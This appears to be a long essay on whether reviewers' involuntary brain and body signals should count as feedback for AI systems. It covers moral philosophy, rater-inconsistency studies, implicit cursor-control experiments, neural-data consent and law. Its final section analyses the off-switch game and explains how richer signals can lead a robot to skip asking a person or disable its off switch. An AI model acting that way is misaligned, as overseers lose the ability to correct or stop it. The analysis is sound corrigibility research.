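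Arpaly's theory is about when a person deserves praise, and deserving praise for a feeling is different from having given an order. So even if a brain response, like conduct, may reveal a person's values without her endorsement, the theory doesn't give that response the authority of an order. The theory also requires the feeling to be a response to the right reasons. Readers believe this of Huck because they have followed him and Jim for many chapters. If someone who knew nothing else about Huck had recorded a single wave of nausea, it could have been motion sickness from the canoe.

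Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck's judgment was settled. Twain later revised the episode for public readings and had Huck say that he "couldn't seem to tell" whether he was doing right or wrong. If so, Huck was confused when he met the two men and had no settled judgment to act against, and only his earlier resolution kept him going.

Huck's conscience is not a good example of reflection either. He feels guilty whether he wants to or not, and in Twain's reading version he complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week whichever choice he made. A decoder for guilt would have registered a strong response in both cases, so it would have been useless for telling the two choices apart.

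Bennett's example of a conscience that defeated sympathy is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler's physician thought that an inner division caused his stomach convulsions. Bennett agrees, and takes them as a sign that Himmler's human sympathies conflicted with his principles. Holton replies that Himmler had discussed his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, before he had killed anyone, and attributed them to the effort of self-discipline. Himmler also told his generals that it would be a crime to worry about their victims, and there is no evidence that he felt any sympathy for them. Bennett gave Himmler too much credit by inferring sympathy from stomach pains, and a developer could make the same mistake by assuming that people's bodily reactions reveal moral objections to what they consciously approve.

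Bennett's general advice, that people should test their principles against their sympathies and sometimes change the principles, doesn't depend on that example. The poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but what he saw there made him almost a pacifist. His horror mattered because he thought about it and changed his mind. Principles are useful too, because they guide people who are too angry, depressed or selfish to feel much sympathy. Following Bennett's advice in oversight would mean showing the reviewer her own error response and letting her decide whether it is a reason to change her rating.

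### Whether reflection finds anything

This advice assumes that reflection improves people's judgments, or at least shows them what they think. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered evidence that people often don't know why they choose as they do. In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

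Giving reasons can also change the judgment. For *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (the average correlation was 0.55). Among students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, the average correlation was 0.11. They probably gave weight to whatever was easiest to put into words.

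The stockings experiment and the raters who defended answers they had rejected both show that a reviewer's explanation of her rating may not give its true cause. She can still endorse the rating without knowing what caused it. The jam experiment suggests that analyzing the reasons for a taste can make a judgment less accurate, at least if experts are the right standard for other people's tastes. Checking a date in an AI model's answer is a different kind of reflection, and it usually improves the judgment.

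Sometimes a rater may have no opinion to discover by reflecting. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings of AI answers come from people with no real preference, who answer because the task requires it. One rater scored the same short AI greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, and a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. Across prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

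Raters who were more consistent than the median scored prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model, and it might not, since careless ratings can be consistent too. Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters understand a word, such as when one reliably takes "helpful" to mean informative and another reliably takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

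People's answers to serious moral questions change too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the cases, twice in each session, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time. Their answers were less stable on cases with more conflicting considerations, and slightly less stable when they took longer to decide. The link with decision time doesn't show that thinking made people inconsistent, because those who are torn between two patients are likely both to take longer and to change their minds.

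Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those from further thought, from arbitrary ones due to tiredness or inattention. Their data often fit both explanations. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. An AI system should follow the new pattern only in the first case. The researchers conclude that developers can't tell the two apart from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well.

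This remedy has limits, because Nisbett and Wilson taught psychologists to distrust the reasons people give for their choices. But a reason can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe what caused the choice. If a participant says that she now ignores patients' past drinking because it seems unfair to punish them for it, she has stated a policy. A developer can test that policy on new cases, and she can be held to it or give it up.

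None of this shows that involuntary signals are more reliable. These studies didn't measure brain responses, which may vary just as much from day to day. If a rater had no deeper opinion about the greeting "Hello", a brain response to it wouldn't reveal one. Sensors that detect tiredness could still help separate the two kinds of change.

### What she would think under ideal conditions

Since real reflection is unreliable, a philosopher might appeal instead to what the reviewer would endorse if she knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the general view that an idealised version of a person determines what is valuable for her. This view explains simple mistakes well. For example, someone who devotes himself to a puppy's happiness, unaware that it is a robot with no feelings, would want to know.

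It is much harder to say what counts as an ideal process of reflection in general. A person with full information would need a mind so much larger than a human one that her values might look alien to the person she started as. Her final values might also depend on the order in which she learned things. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it would come to agree with it and be glad she had read it, though beforehand she might reasonably call it brainwashing.

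A person could choose the process of reflection herself, but her present views about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. If her idealised self chooses it instead, the definition is circular, and a process that brainwashed her into approving of brainwashing would pass the test. Different processes might agree on many questions, which would make the problem less serious. Carlsmith concludes that a person can treat her hypothetical selves as advisers, but she has to decide which of them to trust.

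The premise that the reviewer's will is whatever she "would" stand by has a weakness. Suppose a decoder could predict from her first EEG response, with 95% accuracy, what she would think after a day's reflection. If hypothetical endorsement were enough for authority, the decoder's output would have a strong claim to direct the system, and she would never need to reflect. To rule this out, as it was supposed to, the argument has to require that she actually endorse something, though a very good prediction of her answer would still be an excellent reason to ask her.

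Relying on people's actual endorsement is also a problem, because an AI system can influence what they endorse. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form many of their preferences through the tools they use and the questions they are asked, so measuring a preference can change it. The paper makes reflective endorsement one of several conditions on how AI may influence people. The resulting values should also rest on good information and be protected from manipulation. A reviewer who reflects for an hour on material that the system wrote for her may endorse her judgment without being well informed or protected from manipulation.

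The authority of a reviewer's instruction therefore can't depend on ideal reflection, and it doesn't need to. The instruction has authority because the reviewer is entitled to give it and gave it intentionally. Reflection makes the instruction more likely to be good, and may lead her to replace it.

### Agreeing to a signal in advance

A person can also decide beforehand what effect her involuntary responses should have. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He also orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be let go, and when he begs, they follow that order.

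The reviewer might likewise tell her system, "If my EEG shows an error response, hold the answer until I have read it again." She has then chosen what each response does, even though the responses themselves are involuntary. Railways have used a similar arrangement for over a century. A driver who collapses lets go of a handle, and the train brakes. The train should stop even though the driver gave no order, because the people in charge of it decided that it should.

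So the effect of an involuntary signal can depend indirectly on what a person stands by. The authority comes from her instruction, and the EEG only triggers that instruction. If an engineer connected the same cap to the same queue without the agreement of anyone entitled to give it, an identical brain response would have no authority.

Her endorsement covers a particular use of the signal. The imaginary decoder flagged 260 answers in 1,000, and she disapproved of only 80 of those. She might gladly read 260 answers twice to catch 80 bad ones. She would probably not agree to have the system reject all 260, since that would throw away 180 answers she likes. She also hasn't agreed to have the system release every answer the decoder doesn't flag, which would include 20 of the 100 answers she disapproved of.

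Such an agreement lapses when the facts behind it change. The developer may replace the decoder with one that makes different mistakes. The AI model may have learned in training to write errors that draw weaker brain responses. The reviewer's employer may start using the recordings to judge how hard she works. She did not agree to any of these changes, though she might if someone explained them. Ulysses's order also had a natural end, because his crew could untie him once the ship had passed the island. Bennett refuses to give even his sympathies "a blank cheque in advance", and a reviewer gives the sensor one if she accepts it for all purposes and with no end date.

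It is harder to say what should happen if she tells the system to ignore the cap while the agreement is still in force. The crew were right to ignore Ulysses because he had predicted exactly how the song would affect him, the effect was brief, and they couldn't hear it themselves. Holton defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution without a good reason, and by that standard Ulysses had asked the crew to protect him from weakness of will.

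By the same standard, Huck was arguably weak-willed twice, first when he gave up his promise not to tell on Jim and again when he gave up his plan to turn him in. The second lapse was among the best things he ever did. If he had asked a crew to hold him to the plan, and they had treated Jim's words as a Siren song, they would have delivered Jim to the slave hunters. But Jim's words ought to have affected Huck's judgment, and Huck hadn't foreseen any particular threat to it.

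A reviewer who takes off the cap is usually more like Huck than Ulysses. She may be sick of false alarms, or have learned something new about the decoder since she agreed to use it. Her withdrawal should then end the arrangement. The exception is a risk she named beforehand, such as her habit of approving everything in the last hour of a long shift. Even then, nobody needs to make her keep the cap on, because the system can pass the flagged answers to a colleague who has just started work.

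## Whether an involuntary signal can be explained, withdrawn or consented to

A reviewer who takes off the cap stops the recording, but she can't take back the responses it has already captured. She also can't explain what she meant by them, because she didn't mean anything by them. Philosophers who write about testimony have tried to describe what a signal lacks when nobody meant anything by it, and their work also explains why people expect involuntary signals to be more honest than words.

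### Telling and showing

In "Meaning" (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on a child's skin mean measles only if the child has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted and there are seats left. Grice called the spots' meaning natural and the bell's non-natural. In his account, someone who means something non-naturally intends her audience to believe it, and to believe it partly because they recognise that intention.

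He compared showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with somebody else with drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would worry the man even if he had found it on the floor, but the drawing would worry him only if he realised that someone was trying to tell him something.

If a reviewer clicks "approve" by mistake, the click still means approval, but it is false. If a noise in the corridor caused her involuntary error response, the response never meant disapproval, and a developer who took it that way misread it. In a sense, then, an involuntary signal can't be false, but developers can still misread it, just as doctors can misdiagnose measles spots.

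Richard Moran's "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005) starts from a puzzle about evidence. A cigarette butt in an ashtray is evidence to a detective, but it loses most of its value if he discovers that somebody left it there for him to find. Speakers also always choose their words to make somebody believe something. If words were only evidence, we ought to trust them less for being deliberate, and prefer blushes and slips of the tongue. The case for training AI systems on brain responses follows the same reasoning.

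Moran thinks this reasoning misunderstands what telling is. When a person tells someone something, she gives an assurance that it is true. She takes responsibility for its truth, and her listener may ask for her reasons and complain if it turns out to be false. She can do this only because she speaks deliberately, so she can't give an assurance by blushing, which is involuntary.

Jennifer Lackey and others have objected that an assurance doesn't make a statement more likely to be true. An eavesdropper has as good a reason to believe a speaker as the person she is addressing, although she has assured the eavesdropper of nothing. The objection is right about accuracy. A sincere but incompetent reviewer can take responsibility for hundreds of wrong verdicts, and a developer who only wants to predict errors should use whichever signal predicts them best. But an assurance gives others someone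 they can question later. If a reviewer rejects an answer, her supervisor can ask why, and she can reply that she misread the date. The supervisor can ask this even about a click she made out of habit, though she may have little to say.

### Whether anyone can trust a pupil

Philosophers also distinguish trusting a person from relying on a thing. Annette Baier, in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), used the story that Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because he had never agreed to tell them the time. In an earlier paper than the one on Huckleberry Finn, Holton argued that trusting someone means relying on her while being ready to feel betrayed if she fails. People get angry when a car breaks down, but few think the car has wronged them.

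On these accounts, a pupil's response can be reliable but not trustworthy. Researchers who call involuntary signals trustworthy usually mean that they are reliable, which is a reasonable and testable claim. The term is misleading when it suggests that the signal also has the standing of a trusted colleague's testimony.

Another philosopher, C. Thi Nguyen, disagrees that we can trust only people. He describes trust as relying on something without questioning it, so a climber can trust a rope. A developer could trust a pupil decoder in that sense, but it would be a bad idea because such decoders would raise so many false alarms.

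A developer who uses a decoder trusts whoever built it, chose its labels and set its threshold. The reviewer, however, has made no promise about how her pupils will respond. She is in the same position as Kant, whose neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk, and like him she may not know that anyone is watching.

### A cursor that people steered without knowing it

*Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known experiment that put people in this position. Nineteen participants wearing 64-electrode caps watched a four-by-four grid of points with a red target in one corner. Every few seconds a cursor jumped to one of up to eight neighbouring points. After each jump, participants pressed one key if the move was acceptable for reaching the target and another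 if it wasn't.

For the first 600 jumps the cursor moved at random while the researchers recorded EEG. The brain's response about 180 milliseconds after a jump changed steadily as the cursor's direction turned further from the target. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each person to tell jumps straight at the target from jumps at least 135 degrees off course. Each decoder used brain activity between 50 and 450 milliseconds after a jump, much of which came from the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead.

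In the next stage, which sixteen of the participants did, the decoder steered the cursor. The system had no information about which corner held the target. After each jump, the decoder classified the person's response as "correct" or "incorrect", which made the cursor more or less likely, respectively, to go in that direction again. A press release on idw, a German science news service, compares this to the children's game of calling out "hot" and "cold".

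| Typical number of jumps to reach the target | 4 × 4 grid | 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 27 | 90 |
| Steered by the person's EEG | 13 | 23 |
| Steered by perfect feedback (simulated) | 10 | 14 |

On the small grid, the gap between random movement and perfect feedback was 17 jumps, and EEG feedback closed 14 of them (82%). On the larger grid, which was not used to train the decoder, it closed 88% of the gap. It did so even though the decoder was right about individual jumps only about 70% of the time, according to a later report by members of the same team. Repeated readings can make up for many errors. If a decoder is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five readings is right about 84% of the time.

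The participants had signed consent forms and knew that the researchers were recording their brains, but they did not know that they were steering the cursor. Grissmann, Zander and colleagues (2017), in *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control*, add that people noticed the cursor getting better but didn't know why.

The researchers had asked participants to judge every jump by pressing a key, but the system only stored the key presses and never used them to control the cursor. The EEG may have picked up these deliberate judgments, which limits what the experiment shows about involuntary signals. Someone idly watching the cursor might have produced a much weaker response. The EEG also did no better than asking would have, since a cursor that obeyed accurate key presses would have needed about as many jumps as the one with perfect feedback.

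Zander and colleagues see an advantage in feedback that doesn't depend on a person's decision. When people give feedback consciously, they may have to weigh competing interpretations, settle on one and turn it into a command. These steps do take time and effort, but they are also part of thinking the matter over, which a reviewer checking a medical answer ought to do.

The researchers also imagine an electronic book that changes its plot according to the reader's emotional responses, without the reader needing to know. They warn that a system which can use unconscious responses endangers informed consent, and say that users should always have full information about its goals and actions.

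### Attention or approval

The cursor experiment had a flaw that no participant could have pointed out. The target was the only red point on the grid, so every good jump also brought the cursor closer to something eye-catching. The decoder might have been detecting what caught people's attention (salience) rather than what they approved of (valence). Either signal would have steered the cursor to the target in the corner. But if someone had wanted the cursor to avoid the red point, a decoder that detected attention would have moved it there anyway.

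Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues (2019) separated salience from valence in *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*. An abstract in the Neuroadaptive Technology Conference's *NAT19 Programme* (2022) describes the design. Eight people watched a cursor on a larger grid with only the centre highlighted. The cursor was supposed to reach the centre in one condition and stay away from it in the other. A jump towards the centre therefore looked identical in both conditions but was good in the first and bad in the second.

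The decoder distinguished jumps towards the centre from jumps away from it with 83% accuracy when the centre was the goal and 71% when it was the place to avoid. If it had been detecting only attention or only approval, the two figures should have been about the same, because people saw the same things in both conditions and good and bad jumps would have been equally distinct. The gap suggests that it detected a mixture of the two, which reinforce each other when the goal is eye-catching and conflict when it isn't. The sources of the activity support this reading, since activity at the back of the brain depended on the direction of the jump and not on the goal, while activity near the front depended on both. Another possible explanation, which this evidence supports less, is that "stay away" was a harder instruction to follow.

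The team later tested the idea again with a semicircular grid and presented the work at the Neuroadaptive Technology Conference (2022). A decoder built to isolate approval relied more on the medial prefrontal cortex, and one built to isolate attention relied more on areas at the back of the head. The decoders also relied on different brain areas depending on which instruction people had followed first. This order effect did not show up in reaction times, and the researchers found it only by mapping the brain areas each decoder used.

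The original cursor probably responded to approval to some extent, but its success can't show how much. Eight people is also a small sample. A better test would be to train the decoder while the centre is the goal, then use it to steer the cursor when the centre is the place to avoid.

Who could discover the problem matters just as much for oversight. If the cursor had used the key presses, a participant who saw it heading the wrong way could have pointed out that they had pressed "not acceptable" for that move. But participants didn't know that anyone had taken their response as approval, so they couldn't object that a jump had only caught their eye. Researchers with access to the recordings had to run another experiment to raise that objection for them.

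### Three ways to correct a reading

Suppose the reviewer's EEG shows an error response at the word "disinterested", which the AI model has used correctly to mean "impartial". She took the word for a mistake, then remembered what it means, but the system has flagged the answer. Three things could now be corrected, and different people have the power to correct them.

| What gets corrected | With a deliberate rating | With an involuntary signal | Who has the power |
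|---|---|---|---|
| The signal itself | She changes or explains her rating | Impossible, though she can comment on the response | The reviewer |
| The way the system reads it | The developer changes how the reward model uses ratings | The developer retrains the decoder | The developer |
| The system's conclusion | Someone releases the answer | Someone releases the answer | Whoever is in charge of the answer |

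She loses only the ability to correct the signal itself. The brain response was a real reaction to the word, so there is nothing in it to revise. She can still say that the word is fine after all, but that is a new, deliberate judgment, which somebody then has to weigh against the recording.

The other two corrections are still possible, but she controls neither unless the designers arrange it. To fix the decoder, the developer would need to find out that rare words trigger it, collect examples and retrain it. Her comment might start that process, but she couldn't finish it. Releasing the answer is much easier, and she could do it herself if the system gave her a button. Both corrections depend on her knowing that the system took a reading, what it concluded and whom to tell, and the participants in the cursor study knew none of this.

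A designer might try to restore the reviewer's ability to correct her signals by showing her each decoded response and letting her discard it before it has any effect. If she is honest and unhurried, she will discard the false alarms and keep the rest. But if her manager wants the queue cleared, she can discard everything. Letting her withdraw signals therefore also lets her distort the record, and involuntary signals were attractive mainly because she couldn't do that.

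A designer can't avoid this trade-off, but can choose where to make it. The discard button could stop a response from affecting the answer while still letting an independent auditor see how many responses each team discards. If one team discards nearly everything, the auditor has a reason to ask about its manager. But the reviewer would have to know about the auditor, and may then discard fewer responses than she would like.

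Some systems are built to take readings that the person never agreed to give. Zander and colleagues suggest that a computer could choose what to show in order to provoke an informative response, in effect questioning the brain directly. *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, a final report on related work for the DFG, Germany's main research funder, warns that people can neither choose when to feel an emotion nor prevent a computer from detecting and using it. That is a little too strong, since people can take off the sensor cap and some can learn to interfere with a recording. But while wearing the cap, a reviewer can't withhold a single response the way she could decline to answer a written question.

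### What the owners of sleep headbands agreed to

A person can consent to a recording without consenting to everything a company later does with it. In November 2026, *Science* published an investigation of companies that sell headbands for sleep and meditation. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that such companies hold tens of millions of hours of EEG, and that several have used it to develop brain foundation models, large AI models trained on many people's brain data. Their privacy policies didn't at first state this explicitly.

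The Canadian company Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband, trained a model on about 50,000 hours of its customers' recordings. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI*, writes that when *Science* asked about this, Interaxon's marketing chief agreed that users should be explicitly informed. The company changed its policy, but it had already trained the model.

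Interaxon's customers bought a device to help them sleep, and recordings of their brain activity ended up in a model with other purposes. Nobody has reported that Interaxon used these recordings to judge an AI system, but a developer who collects reviewers' EEG to check answers could also end up using it for other purposes.

Interaxon removed names and email addresses before the data was used to train AI. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study that identified people from their resting EEG with 88.4% accuracy, though only among 17 people, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Muse headbands have fewer electrodes than clinical systems, so identifying people from their recordings may be harder.

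The investigation covered 57 companies that collect brain data. Only six said explicitly that they wouldn't sell the data, and more than two-thirds allowed it to pass to anyone who bought the company. Eleven had a privacy policy only for visitors to their website, and four had no privacy policy at all.

Withdrawing consent after training is difficult because deleting a recording from a company's files doesn't remove what a model learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without that person's data, which can be very expensive. A developer can prepare for withdrawals by splitting the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their outputs. Then only the model trained on that person's data has to be retrained. The combined model may be less accurate, because each separate model learns from less data.

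Ratings, like EEG recordings, are hard to remove from a reward model once it has been trained on them. But a reviewer who regrets a thumbs-up from last year knows that she gave it and can probably say what was wrong with it, whereas she wouldn't know which parts of a year of EEG recordings to correct.

Specialists haven't settled how to handle requests to withdraw data. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026) summarises a January 2026 meeting where advisers to the US National Institutes of Health considered how people might remove their data from a trained model. There, the lawyer Barbara Evans described the limits of informed consent and a shift towards duties on whoever holds the data, such as enforceable standards for who may use it and how. Such duties suit involuntary signals well because they don't depend on the person noticing a misuse. But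 they give individuals less control, since a company can meet every standard and still use a person's recordings for something she dislikes.

### Where the law draws the line

American constitutional law draws a distinction close to Grice's. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), police had a doctor take blood from Armando Schmerber, who was in hospital after a car crash and had refused the test. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the amendment covers testimony and other communication but not physical evidence such as blood, which the state may sometimes take without the suspect's consent.

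An involuntary brain response doesn't fit neatly into either category. It resembles a blood sample because the person doesn't assert anything, but investigators would want it for what it reveals about her mind. The Court remarked in passing that lie-detector tests may really be a way to obtain testimony, and that judging guilt from "physiological responses, whether willed or not" would offend the spirit of the amendment, but it didn't have to decide the point.

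The legal scholar Nita Farahany, in "Incriminating Thoughts" (2012), argued that the line between testimony and physical evidence doesn't suit neuroscience, and that existing doctrine could leave automatic responses with little protection. Courts also find the line hard to apply outside neuroscience. In 2024 and 2025, two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether making a suspect unlock a phone with his thumbprint counts as testimony. The Fifth Amendment also restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop a private employer from offering reviewers a job that requires wearing a cap that records brain activity.

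Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employee's consent is not an exception. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which include physiological measurements. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The preamble to the EU AI Act lists surprise and satisfaction as emotions, so an employer in the EU who rewarded an AI model for satisfaction decoded from its reviewers' signals would probably be breaking the law. The preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so using pupil size or EEG to detect that a reviewer is too tired to rate well may be allowed. Error responses are harder to classify. A developer could argue that noticing a mistake is a thought and not a feeling, but a regulator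 might answer that the system treats the response as displeasure. The preamble's reasons for banning emotion recognition at work include its poor reliability and the unequal power of employers and staff, and better decoders would address only the reliability.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person who has consented to the use of her data can withdraw consent at any time, but this doesn't make earlier use unlawful. European regulators also doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because refusing may have bad consequences for them. In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. California's definition excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so it may not cover feelings inferred from camera footage of a person's face, though it does cover the same feelings inferred from an EEG.

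International standards go further but are not binding. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity. Open Knowledge's *the neurotech booth at rightscon that never happened* (2026) notes that the Recommendation also stressed the urgent need to apply existing legal frameworks.

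The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argues in *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, 8 September 2026) that protecting each person's data isn't enough, because the devices, models, cloud services and business practices around the data already reflect political, economic and moral choices. The group accepts that many of the capabilities it worries about are still unevenly developed. Its argument also applies to the corrections described above. A reviewer's consent determines whether the company may record her, but the company still decides what the decoder counts as disapproval, and she has no say in that unless a rule or contract gives her one.

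### People who cannot speak, or dare not

A serious objection is that the concern for explaining and withdrawing feedback assumes people are able to give it. Some people can't speak or press a button, and others can but would suffer for giving honest feedback. If developers use only deliberate judgments, they will get nothing from the first group and misleading approval from the second.

Brain recordings already let some paralysed people communicate. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with electrodes implanted in the part of his brain that controls speech. The system turns his attempts to speak into text. Nearly a year after the operation, the researchers added control of a mouse pointer, and he has since used it about two hours a day on average to write, browse the web and join video calls.

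But he moves the pointer deliberately, by imagining movements. He can stop, correct a word or say that the computer got it wrong. Some patients who had seemed to be unconscious have also used brain signals deliberately. In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues asked 54 people with severe disorders of consciousness to imagine playing tennis or walking around their homes while lying in an fMRI scanner. Five of them could change their brain activity on request, and one used the two scenes to answer yes-or-no questions. In both cases, people were communicating deliberate judgments through brain activity, which is very good evidence for brain–computer interfaces but offers little support for involuntary signals.

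Involuntary signals do have a role when a person can't respond deliberately. Nurses estimate pain in people with advanced dementia partly from their breathing, moaning and facial expressions. The patient can't explain or withdraw a grimace, but she can't explain or withdraw any other signal either, so using it takes no control away from her. An AI system helping to care for her should take her grimaces into account. Somebody who knows her would have to correct its interpretations on her behalf, and might know, for example, that she has always screwed up her face at bright light.

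The reviewer who is afraid to reject an answer is in a different position, because she has a judgment and has decided to keep it to herself. An error response could reveal that she saw the mistake she approved. Whether that helps her depends on who sees the recording. If it goes to an outside auditor, it might show that the company is pressing its staff to approve bad answers. If it goes to her manager, he learns that she disagrees with him, which she was trying to hide.

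The secret ballot protects voters under pressure by hiding their choices from anyone who might punish them, while leaving those choices in their hands. A sensor run by a reviewer's employer lets the employer, who might punish her, see reactions she didn't choose to share. An anonymous way to reject answers would give a frightened reviewer most of the sensor's supposed benefits and also let her explain her reasons.

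Sensors might still help where people don't believe that the channel is anonymous, or have stopped noticing how often they give in. An auditor could collect error responses from a whole department and publish only the overall figure, for instance that reviewers' brains responded to 40% of the planted mistakes they approved. The auditor would need to compare this figure with those from departments under no such pressure, since people also approve mistakes out of haste or second thoughts. The company would have to explain the result, without any reviewer having to answer for her own recording.

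## When a stated judgment should overrule an inferred preference

An auditor can spend months comparing reviewers' clicks with their brain responses, but an AI system that receives both signals while it works may have only seconds to decide which to act on. Deferring means following the person's stated instruction even when the system's own estimate of what she wants differs. Some researchers hope a system built to serve a person will defer to her without a special rule, because asking her usually leads to better results. But this argument depends on the system knowing less than she does about what she wants, so it gets weaker if developers also give the system her brain signals.

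### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action and a person who can switch it off. Let $U$ be the value of the action to her, where doing nothing is worth 0. The robot's objective is to get her as much value as possible, but it is uncertain about $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow or stop it.

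If the robot doesn't wait, it does best to act when its average estimate of $U$ is positive and to switch itself off when the estimate is negative. Its expected result is then $\max(E[U],0)$. If it waits and she is perfectly rational, she allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so the expected result is $E[\max(U,0)]$. The gain from waiting is the difference:

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

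$\Delta$ is never negative, because she stops only actions that would make her worse off. When the robot would otherwise have acted, $\Delta$ equals the average harm she prevents.

Suppose the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$, which is zero or positive, and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \mu\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

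where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below it.

| Mean estimate of the action's value | Standard deviation | Gain from letting her decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | about 0.000000005 |

In the last row the robot is almost certain that she would allow the action, so asking her is almost worthless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve a typically unrealistic assumption and works out the robot's choice for any set of beliefs. Without the bell curve the exact figures would change, but the gain from asking would still disappear as the robot becomes sure that the action is harmless.

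People also make mistakes. Suppose she presses the wrong button one time in ten, whatever is at stake. Waiting still gains 0.32 in the first row, but it loses 0.05 in the last row, because she would block a good action a tenth of the time and have almost no bad ones to catch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a model in which people err mostly when little depends on the choice, and they find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. In their example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

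Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence justifies will defer more but help her less. This loss is larger when the robot has many actions to choose from.

### How richer signals weaken the reason to defer

The robot in this game defers because the person's decision is evidence about $U$, not because she is entitled to decide. If another source provides the same evidence, the robot no longer has a reason to wait.

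Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their model, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot had other sources, it might do better by disabling the switch, collecting the information and then deciding for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a condition for deference, along with a robot that isn't overconfident and a person whose decisions are rational enough to be informative.

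A brain decoder could be such a source. Suppose the robot's belief about $U$ starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that asking her is worth 0.40. A decoder then estimates from her EEG that $U$ is 1, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. Combining this estimate with its earlier belief gives the robot a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Asking her is now worth only 0.007. If she loses 0.01 by being interrupted, the robot will act without asking.

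A commenter on *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* warns that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, "stops being corrigible if it can accurately predict you". A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The commenter doesn't object to using brain data, but wants methods with principled reasons to expect that more data will lead to better outcomes.

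An accurate decoder would do little harm in the example, since she would nearly always have agreed. A biased decoder is more dangerous. Suppose it mistakes her response to confident writing for satisfaction and adds 1.5 to its estimate. The action is worth −0.5 to her, but the decoder again reports 1. The robot puts the chance of harm below 4% and acts without asking. If the robot took four readings that averaged 1, it would put the chance of harm at about 1 in 20,000. The extra readings would make it much more confident without reducing the bias.

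*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and an AI assistant who each know something the other doesn't. In the paper's example, the person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1 or version 2, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The code is equally likely to suit either version.

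| Her computer | Value of running version 1 code | Value of running version 2 code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

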